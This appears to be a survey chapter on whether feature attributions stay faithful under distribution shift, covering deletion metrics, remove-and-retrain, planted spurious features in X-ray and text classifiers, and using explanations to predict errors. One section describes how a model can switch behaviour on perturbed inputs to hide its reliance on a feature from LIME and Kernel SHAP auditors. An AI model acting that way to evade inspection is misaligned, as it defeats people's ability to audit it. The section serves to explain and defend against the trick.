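Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that "The soup was cold and the service dreadful" is a negative review, and 0.50 for a blank text, a drop of 0.45. The table compares an attribution that picks "cold" and "dreadful" with one that picks "was" and "and".

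| Words picked | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, dreadful | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| was, and | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

### Review classifiers outside their training domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) used these measures in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* to test whether attributions become less faithful under shift. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on each of six review datasets: SST and IMDB (films), Yelp (businesses), and three from Amazon (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They tested each model on its own dataset and on two others, for 12 out-of-domain tests in total. F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, fell in all 12, by up to 10.7 points.

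The study compared five attribution methods with a baseline that ranked words at random. Attention scores words by the weights the network uses to combine them, and scaled attention multiplies those weights by their gradients. Input-times-gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, and DeepLift compares each unit's activity on the two texts. The study averaged each method's scores from keeping or masking the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

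Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness to be lower out of domain, but in many cases the scores were higher. The table shows their average comprehensiveness scores for the six in-domain tests and the 12 out-of-domain tests.

| Method | In domain | Out of domain | Lead over random, in domain | Lead over random, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.218 | – | – |
| Scaled attention | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.212 | 0.228 |
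| Attention | 0.230 | 0.277 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.228 | 0.262 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.222 | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| DeepLift | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The average score rose for every method, including the random baseline, which cannot have become more faithful. Subtracting the baseline's score removes most of the apparent improvement. The baseline's comprehensiveness rose in 10 of the 12 tests, though its sufficiency rose in only four.

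For the models trained on Amazon reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was no higher than the random baseline's in any of the six out-of-domain tests. Scaled attention beat the random baseline and every other method in every test.

Raw sufficiency scores can be misleading, even for scaled attention. When the model trained on Yelp was tested on SST, the score for scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but the score for random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so scaled attention's lead over random fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

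The normalisation may explain part of the rise in comprehensiveness. Suppose the classifier gives an unfamiliar review a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.95, and blanking the text lowers it by only 0.30. If the prediction is also more fragile, deleting two unimportant words might lower it by 0.06. Their comprehensiveness would then be 0.06/0.30 = 0.20, compared with 0.04 for "was" and "and" above. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not establish the cause, but they recommend trusting an attribution out of domain only if it beats a random one.

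They also tested whether faithfulness scores predict how well a second classifier performs when it is trained on only the words that an attribution selects, a method called FRESH. Across the attribution methods, sufficiency or comprehensiveness correlated significantly with the second classifier's F1 in only four cases. When the Yelp model was applied to SST, the correlation was negative (−0.67) for both measures.

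A classifier that receives only the words selected by a first stage avoids part of the faithfulness problem, because it cannot have used any other words. In another version, HardKuma, the model learns selection and classification jointly. Its out-of-domain F1 was not significantly different from that of a model trained on full texts in 9 of 12 tests. Users still don't know why the first stage chose those words, and using this approach means replacing the original classifier.

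### A training method for more faithful attributions

One can also train the model so that attributions describe it better. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes REGEX, which adds three goals to ordinary training. Two limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The third pulls the model's attention towards the words that integrated gradients ranks highest. Training takes about twice as long.

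Li and colleagues used the same datasets and attribution methods as Chrysostomou and Aletras, and their figures for ordinary training match. They therefore tested a remedy but did not independently replicate the earlier result.

REGEX raised most scores, but part of the gain again appeared for random words. For the musical-instrument model on its own reviews, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.34 to 0.82, and that of random words from 0.16 to 0.52. The new model is better at recognising the class from arbitrary fragments of a review. The lead of scaled attention over random words grew by 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.30, which is a quarter of its raw gain of 0.48.

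Comprehensiveness sometimes fell. For the pantry model on its own reviews, the score for plain attention dropped from 0.31 to 0.14, just below the random score of 0.15.

Li and colleagues report that after REGEX, scores were higher in domain than out of domain except for the Yelp model, but their comprehensiveness scores for the SST model do not fit this summary. With scaled attention, that model scored 0.56 on SST, 0.75 on IMDB and 0.70 on Yelp, while the random score stayed near 0.2, so scaled attention's margin over random was larger on the shifted reviews.

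Comparing models in this way has a further problem, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate with two linear models. Each adds up four features, all equal to 1, with these weights:

- The first model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- The second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Both models output 1, and the perfect attribution for each is its list of weights. Deleting the first model's features in order of importance lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90, which is higher only because that model relies on fewer features.

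Edin and colleagues find the deletion orders with the highest and lowest possible scores for each model and input, then place the attribution's score on a scale from 0 to 1 between these limits. A perfect attribution therefore gets 1 for any model and input, which dividing by the drop for a blank text does not ensure. In tests on 12 language models, this rescaling often changed which model appeared most faithful, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

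They list eleven studies whose conclusions may be misleading for this reason, including both studies of shifted reviews. The limits also vary between inputs, so the problem can affect comparisons of a single model's results on familiar and unfamiliar reviews. The finding that scaled attention did best within each model is therefore more secure than any claim that faithfulness rose or fell under shift.

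### Deletion as a second shift

Deleting features adds an artificial shift to whatever shift the input already had. For example, an X-ray film with a grey square over the joint is unlike any film in the training data, so the prediction may change because the altered input is unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

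A bad attribution can look good in a deletion test. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. Deleting features in this order still reduced the original model's accuracy quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the deletions reached the informative features.

The remove-and-retrain test trains new networks at each level of pixel deletion. Gradient maps and integrated gradients appeared to work when networks were not retrained, but in this test they did no better than a random choice of pixels and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

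Retraining means that the test examines a new network, which may rely on features that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, deleting one may have no effect even if the original network relied on it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the scores related to how blurry an attribution is. Retraining on films from the second hospital would also require labels, so the test doesn't suit an engineer who has none.

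Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this diagnosis. They argue that, for one fixed model, removing features is clearly what causes the drop in confidence, but they question what the drop measures. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw the symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its random starting weights. Every attribution depends on that output, and therefore on those weights, although users expect attributions to reflect what the model learned from data.

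Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. On one question-answering dataset, the best set of words found by random search scored 56 points on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, for ordinary models and 32 for the retrained ones. Much of the ordinary models' score had depended on their reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

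A hospital that controls training could use this remedy, but the training examples with parts removed would come from the original hospital. A film from the second hospital with a patch missing would still combine two changes, and training would have covered only the missing patch.

### How a model can hide from LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP also compute their explanations using altered inputs. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a feature from both methods.

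A hypothetical network that scores knee X-rays for arthritis uses the hospital tag unless it detects a grey patch, in which case it uses the joint. An auditor asks for an explanation of its score on an X-ray of a healthy knee with a tag. The network gives the intact X-ray a score of 0.95. On copies altered with grey patches, the score is 0.20 when the joint is visible and 0.50 when a patch covers it.

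LIME fits a linear model almost entirely to the altered copies, so it gives the joint a coefficient of about −0.30 and the tag one close to zero. Kernel SHAP's values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so they have to account for the score of 0.95. But the score jumps by 0.75 only when the last patch is restored, whichever patch that is, so Kernel SHAP divides the jump equally among the patches. If the film has 50 patches, the tag gets a value of 0.015, the same as an empty corner.

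An explanation method can defeat the switch by sampling realistic inputs. It fills the tag's area with what a generative model predicts from the rest of the film, such as plain background, instead of covering it with grey. The switch is not triggered, so the network keeps using the tag, and the score falls when the tag is removed.

How well averaging predictions over plausible replacements for removed words works depends on the quality of the generated replacements. When Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing randomly chosen words, this method often left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method. Masking the words or blocking the network's attention to them worked best.

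Shift also makes it harder to say what is realistic. A generative model trained at the second hospital, where every film has a tag, would probably draw the tag back in. The score would then hardly change, and the explanation would not show the network's reliance on the tag.

### Explanations of language models' internal features

Explanations that use a model's internal activity, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, can also fail under shift. Each feature is a direction from a dictionary, and a weighted sum of a few directions approximates the activity. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that these directions come from activity on the training texts. New texts may produce activity in other directions.

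Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing the main directions in the dictionary with the main directions of the new activity. If $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto these two sets, the gap is

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that the extra activity lost by using the old directions lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$. In the simplest case, all the activity lies along one direction. If shift rotates that direction by 30 degrees, the old dictionary misses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the squared activity, which equals $\Delta^2/2$.

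Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it by regression, without changing which features are active. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled samples of activity. They tested it on two older language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, using recent web text, financial filings and prompts meant to induce false answers. To test faithfulness, they removed the most important features and measured how much the model's output fell.

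On the prompts meant to induce false answers, the remedy raised comprehensiveness for GPT-2 from 0.737 to 0.963 with one type of dictionary. In the same kind of test on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. These results compare explanations only on shifted text, so they show that the old dictionary can be improved there but not how much the shift reduced faithfulness.

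The gap is also a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly. Rotation alone reduced it from 7.63 to 0 for GPT-2, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The improvement required the regression step.

The choice of dictionary can reverse an explanation. For a prompt that GPT-2 completed with "American", Lim and colleagues measured how strongly three features favoured words for nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 with the adapted one, although the model and the strength of the features were the same.

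### Stability

An attribution is stable if it changes little when something that seems unimportant changes, such as a few pixels or the model's random initial weights. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which small, deliberate changes to an input altered the explanation but not the model's output.

An attribution can change sharply between similar inputs even if it is correct. Take a model that outputs the larger of two features. For the input (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. For (0.99, 1.00), the gradients are reversed, though the output is still 1.00. Each gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change. SHAP values, computed with unknown features set to zero, change by only 0.01, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. A user who wants to know what the model relied on would find SHAP more informative here.

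Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the model. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture from four random starting points and compared the top 25% of words by scaled attention. On average, two models shared about half of their highlighted words with ordinary training and about two-thirds with REGEX, while two random selections would share a quarter. They varied the starting weights but not the domain, so this does not show whether the attributions were stable under shift.

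Attributions can differ between retrained models and still be faithful. One knee network may learn to use the tag and another the joint, and both may give the right grade at the first hospital. Faithful attributions for these two networks must differ, and an engineer who saw the difference would know that the networks may behave differently at the second hospital.

An attribution can be stable without being faithful to the model. Hooker and colleagues included an edge detector among their controls. It highlights the same outlines in an image regardless of the network, so retraining cannot change its map. In their retraining test, gradient maps and integrated gradients did no better than the edge detector.

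Chrysostomou and Aletras found a similar pattern with text. For each review, they compared the word rankings from a model trained on that kind of review with those from a model trained on another kind. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient gave rankings that correlated strongly between the two models, but classifiers trained on the words they selected had the lowest F1. Rankings from scaled attention and DeepLift agreed less, but classifiers trained on the words these methods selected scored higher.

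## Experiments with planted spurious features

An attribution can pass a deletion test or stay stable after retraining and still miss the feature that causes errors at a new hospital. Researchers can test for this by planting a spurious feature in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on before they look at any explanation.

### How the experiments work

Researchers add a mark, such as a hospital tag, to every training image of one class and train a model on the result. They train a second model on the original, unmarked images. They then generate explanations for both models' predictions and check whether they can tell the models apart from the explanations.

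First she has to verify that the first model uses the mark, because a model can ignore a feature that predicts the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes artifacts in the data from the artifacts a model uses. An attribute $a$ is an artifact of the data if $P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$ for some label $y$, but a trained model may rely on only some of these artifacts.

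Adebayo and colleagues verify reliance with a spurious score. They take images without the mark that the model assigns to other classes, add the mark, and record how often the prediction switches to the marked class $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = c \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq c\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the mark, and $f$ gives the predicted class. If adding a tag to 200 such films changes the prediction to the tagged class for 180 of them, the score is 0.90. A model counts as spurious if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and mark in the study.

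In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) train several kinds of image classifier on data with shortcuts and compare their accuracy on two test sets, one with the same shortcuts and one without.

The first results with planted features were encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted backgrounds in dog photographs and found that attributions could identify a model's reliance on them, although the researchers knew what to look for. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou and colleagues tested visible and invisible marks and found attributions ineffective for the invisible ones. Bastings and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2021) and found that a method's success depended on the task, the dataset and the shortcut.

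### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the user doesn't know the spurious feature in advance. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted feature was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child just before puberty carried the tag.

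They compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For each map they also drew an ideal version that highlights only the planted feature. They report four comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of a marked image with the ideal map. A high value means that the method finds the mark.
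- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' maps of an unmarked image. A high value means that the map gives no warning when the mark is absent.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a marked image. A high value means that the normal model appears to use the mark too.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a marked image with the ideal map.

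The table gives the results for the tag, averaged over five models with different starting weights. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Task | Method | Known signal | Normal model against ideal map | False alarm | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
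| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hand | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hand | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
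| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The tag-reliant models' maps highlighted the tag, but so did many of the normal models' maps. On dog breeds, the normal models' maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely (0.73 to 0.81) as the tag-reliant models' maps (0.71 to 0.88). With plain gradients, the normal models' maps were slightly closer to the ideal map. The clearest separation was on hand X-rays with integrated gradients, 0.67 against 0.46.

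Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal values on all three tasks, but it also had the highest values for normal models. Earlier work that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that methods of this type respond little to the weights in a network's later layers. If so, a guided backpropagation map would highlight a high-contrast tag whether or not the network used it, as an edge detector would.

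Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for the stripes. For the blurred background, the known-signal values were only 0.13 to 0.35, so even the maps of models that relied on the blur barely resembled the ideal map. (A further table lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, under a label that the paper does not define, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

They also tested two kinds of explanation that do not score pixels. One of these, TCAV, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they included these as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but it did not reliably detect the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones.

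Influence functions ranked more of the marked training images near the top for the spurious models, but a user has to start from a marked image to see this. The top-ranked images also came from the correct class more often for these models, which could give a user false confidence.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these measurements and a study with 200 participants that explanations can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible feature if the user already suspects that it does.

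### How much the similarity values show

Whether a similarity of 0.76 between a normal model's map and the ideal map is high depends on what an uninformative map would score. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, computed the same measures on a toy task with small images of ovals and hearts. An artificial heat map designed to be perfect had a known-signal value of 1.000, and one of pure noise had 0.965. The cause-for-concern values were 0.991 for the perfect map and 0.996 for the noise. On those images, at least, the measures hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

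The cause-for-concern measure also lacks a baseline. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps of untagged images had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale. This difference could be a warning about the tag, but only if two normal models trained from different starting weights produce more similar maps. The paper's tables do not include that comparison.

The ideal map is also an approximation. A high spurious score means that the tag can outweigh the other evidence in an image, but the model may still use that evidence. Suppose the tag adds 8 to the logit margin in favour of the tagged class, while the bones add 3 in a child just before puberty and subtract 3 in any other child. Adding the tag to a film of another child changes the margin from −3 to +5, so the prediction always switches and the spurious score is 1. But on a tagged film of a child just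 before puberty, the bones contribute 3 of the 11 points, so a faithful attribution would give them 27% of the credit and would score lower for not matching the ideal map.

These problems weaken the exact figures more than the general warning. If a network that relies on the tag and a normal network produce similar maps for a tagged film, a radiologist who sees the tag highlighted cannot tell which network she is using.

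An engineer who already suspects the tag can also test for reliance more directly by pasting it onto untagged films and counting how many predictions change, which is how the researchers verified that the classifier relied on it. When she can convincingly add or remove a suspected feature, an attribution is worth using only if it improves on this test.

### Checking a model on films without the tag

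A spurious feature is harder to detect when nobody suspects it. An engineer who checks the network before deployment looks at a sample of films and their maps. If none of the films has a tag, the network has to base its predictions on something else, and the maps may highlight the joint, as they should. The maps can be faithful to every prediction she examines without showing how the network will behave when a film has a tag.

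Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, make the same point about heat maps in general, and conclude that someone without prior knowledge would have to examine a large number of them. The number depends on how common the feature is. If 1% of films have a tag, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of containing no tagged films. If 20% have one, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

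The second figure is closer to Adebayo and colleagues' design, in which every film in one of five classes had the tag. An engineer with a random sample of the training films would almost certainly have seen the tag. The cause-for-concern measure therefore applies to an engineer who lacks such a sample, perhaps because the hospital crops identifying marks before sharing films with an outside auditor. For an engineer who has tagged films, the problem is false alarms.

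### Training a classifier to read explanations

Cardozo and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They replace the human user with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, where 0.5 is chance.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted feature was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each feature, the experiment used 100 spurious and 100 normal models, trained from different starting weights. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested on explanations from the other 30.

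The method has a basis in information theory. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) + \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is the loss that a better classifier could have avoided. If the two kinds of model produce identical distributions, the divergence is 0 and no classifier can beat a coin toss. If the distributions never overlap, it is 1 and a perfect classifier has no loss. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were seldom good enough for the loss to estimate the divergence well.

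The table shows the accuracy for three types of explanation: integrated gradients, influential training examples, and concepts extracted from the network's internal activity. The first number in each cell is for all test images, and the second is for unmarked images from classes that never had the mark.

| Images | Planted feature | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
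| dSprites (flat shapes) | Square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | Square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

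All values are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a spurious model almost perfectly from heat maps of unmarked images in unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps contain no obvious sign a person could use.

This study and that of Adebayo and colleagues mostly measure different things, though their results seem to contradict each other. The divergence score estimates how much information about the model an explanation contains for a reader who has learned to extract it. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled explanations, all from models with the same planted feature or none. An engineer with one network has no such dataset, and to build one she would have to know which feature to plant, so the feature would no longer be unknown. Each classifier dealt with a single planted feature, so the scores also do not show whether one trained on squares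 could recognise reliance on a stripe.

The classifier might be detecting a side effect of the altered training data rather than reliance on the mark. A model that can recognise one class from a square has an easier task and may develop different gradients on all images, including those without the square. The near-perfect accuracy on unmarked images is consistent with this. The side effect might look different in another architecture or with another dataset.

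The studies disagree about the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues treat it as evidence that maps of unmarked images give no warning, while the toy example suggests that the measure could not detect a warning even if the maps gave one. Both sets of results fit the view that explanations contain information about spurious features that people usually cannot see.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts automatically

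If people miss the information, software might be able to extract it. ACE, an early method, divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts to test. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their marked images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heat map for each image, links each map to its most similar neighbours, and groups the maps into clusters, which ideally correspond to different strategies that the model uses. Delzer and Bender demonstrate this on images of handwritten digits, with half the zeros coloured red and all the other digits left white. The maps of the zeros formed one cluster for colour and another for shape. A person still has to look at the clusters and decide which strategy is spurious.

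They then tested SpRAy in harder conditions, with little data and a planted feature so strongly tied to the class label that few images were exceptions. SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with very small groups of exceptions. This matters because several repair methods need labels for which images contain the feature, and SpRAy was meant to provide them.

The most consistent repair method in their comparison, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not need those labels. It uses counterfactuals, which are images changed just enough to flip the model's prediction. If adding a watermark changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the model relies on the watermark. The method adds such images to the training data to remove that reliance. Delzer and Bender also warn that when exceptions are rare in the validation data too, developers cannot reliably tell which repaired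 model is best.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for shortcuts in a model's errors. It learns to extract features shared by images of different classes that the model assigns to the same class. For example, a healthy knee that the network classifies as arthritic would have the same tag as arthritic knees. The method needs labelled images on which the shortcut fails. These are scarce at the first hospital and common at the second.

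Other methods search inside the network. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the computation in a network's layers instead of reconstructing their activity. The weights between its features in different layers are fixed, so researchers can see which features contribute to which others without running the network on a large dataset.

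One way to find shortcuts is to look for features that are strongly connected to a class but seldom appear in images of that class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this method identified graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both consistent with earlier work. These are only two examples, with no hit or false alarm rates for a larger set of classes.

The rule also depends on the reference images. At the first hospital, the tag appears on most arthritic knees, so it would have a strong connection and appear often, and the method classifies features with both properties as causal. To find the tag, the engineer would already need films in which the tag and arthritis were not correlated. Chen, Li and Peng combine images from three datasets to reduce this kind of bias, but a hospital may not have an equivalent.

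On Waterbirds, a benchmark that pairs waterbirds with water backgrounds and landbirds with land, a classifier recognised only 48% of waterbirds on land. Suppressing the transcoder features that were specific to one background raised this to 71%. A standard sparse autoencoder reached 53%, and a method in which people chose the concepts to remove reached 60%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. But the researchers chose the features by sorting the training images by background, so the experiment tested the repair of a shortcut they already knew about.

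A language model can also search for features a classifier might rely on. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) proposes features, generates or edits images to test each one, and records the classifier's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the scores do not separate as expected, it starts again. Ten rounds cost about $3, and most searches ended after two to four rounds.

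The researchers tested the agent on 130 simulated models, each combining an object detector with a detector for some attribute, such as a beach background. If the attribute is absent, the combined model lowers its score. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of simpler methods, and they improved over successive rounds. They were less accurate for dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only to men. The researchers attribute this to the language model's priors. This lower accuracy seriously limits the agent's use for finding unknown shortcuts, because the shortcuts that people have missed are likely to be unexpected.

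In ten further models, the score depended on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. In a knee network where either a narrowed joint or a tag counts as evidence of arthritis, the agent might likewise find the joint and stop before finding the tag.

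This approach measures how the confidence score responds to controlled changes, which requires neither attribution nor access to the network's internal activity. Like pasting a tag onto a film, it is therefore an alternative to attribution maps and possibly also a way to automate their use.

### From planted to natural features

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a feature, but the task may be easier than it is in practice. Adebayo and colleagues excluded models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, so they compared models that relied almost entirely on the spurious feature with models that barely used it. Outside such experiments, a network might use a scanner's contrast as one clue among many, with the contrast changing only 30% of its predictions. The study would have excluded such a network, whose maps would probably differ less from a normal network's.

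Researchers also choose features that they can insert cleanly, one at a time. Naturally occurring spurious features may be gradual, appear in combination or overlap with real signs of disease. For example, older patients may have both more arthritis and lower bone density, so a network trained to detect arthritis could use density as a proxy for age. No part of the X-ray would then be plainly irrelevant.

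Results for one planted feature may not apply to other classes in the same model. *SpurLens* (2025), which studies natural cues, trained simple classifiers for 15 object classes on the image representations of a vision-language model. The effect of spurious cues on recognition depended strongly on the class. An average over a few planted features would hide this variation.

In these experiments, the researcher decides how common a planted feature is and how closely it follows the label. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how many networks in use have such a defect, or what share of the errors at a new hospital it causes. Finding a tag that accounts for 80 of 90 errors is valuable even with a method that raises many false alarms, but if the tag accounts for only five, the burden of unnecessary reviews could outweigh the benefit.

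## Experiments on predicting individual errors from explanations

An explanation can expose a defect in a model without showing which predictions are wrong. The most direct test is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors on shifted inputs, with and without features taken from explanations. If the second model does better with those features, the explanations contain information about errors that is missing from its other inputs.

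### Ye and Durrett's method

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, ran this test on language tasks. They assumed an engineer who could query a model but not alter it, and had 500 labelled examples from the new setting.

Their main model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where it selected exactly the right phrase 85.5% of the time. They then tested it on three shifted datasets. In SQuAD-Adv, each passage ends with an added distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. TriviaQA uses text from the web, and HotpotQA has questions that often require several steps of reasoning. The model was exactly right on 62.1% of the questions in SQuAD-Adv, 53.2% in TriviaQA and 50.7% in HotpotQA.

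The method has four steps:

1. Mask different words in 2,048 copies of the input and run LIME or SHAP on the results, which gives each word $i$ an attribution $\phi_i$.
2. Label each word with the part of the input it belongs to (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech, such as proper noun or verb.
3. For each label $v$, add up the attributions of the words that have it, $F_v = \sum_{i \in v} \phi_i$. This produces 78 features.
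4. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these and other features whether the answer is right. The forest's score replaces the model's confidence.

In an invented example, a model is asked "Which river flows through Vienna?" about a passage on the Danube that ends with the distractor "The Elbe flows through Dresden." If the model answers "the Danube", masking "Vienna" might lower its output a lot, so the feature for proper nouns in the question would be high, say 0.35. If it answers "the Elbe", its answer probably depended little on "Vienna", and the feature might be 0.02.

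Ye and Durrett compare this method with three baselines. The first is raw confidence. The second is a repaired confidence score, from a forest trained on the same 500 examples using the model's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The third is a control that adds the word labels to this forest's inputs but not the attributions, so it can use the number of proper nouns in a question but not whether the model relied on them. They don't include a feature-space score, because the engineer cannot see inside the model.

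In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that the method correctly classified as right or wrong. The second is the area under the coverage–F1 curve, which plots the average F1 of the model's answers against the fraction of questions it answers when it answers only those with the highest scores. F1 measures the quality of an answer and gives partial credit for overlapping words.

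| Shifted data | Raw confidence | Repaired confidence | Control without attributions | With SHAP | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.6 / 70.9 | 63.2 / 76.8 | 63.6 / 77.4 | 69.3 / 82.9 | 70.3 / 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 / 76.7 | 70.6 / 76.6 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 71.8 / 78.2 | 72.0 / 78.7 |
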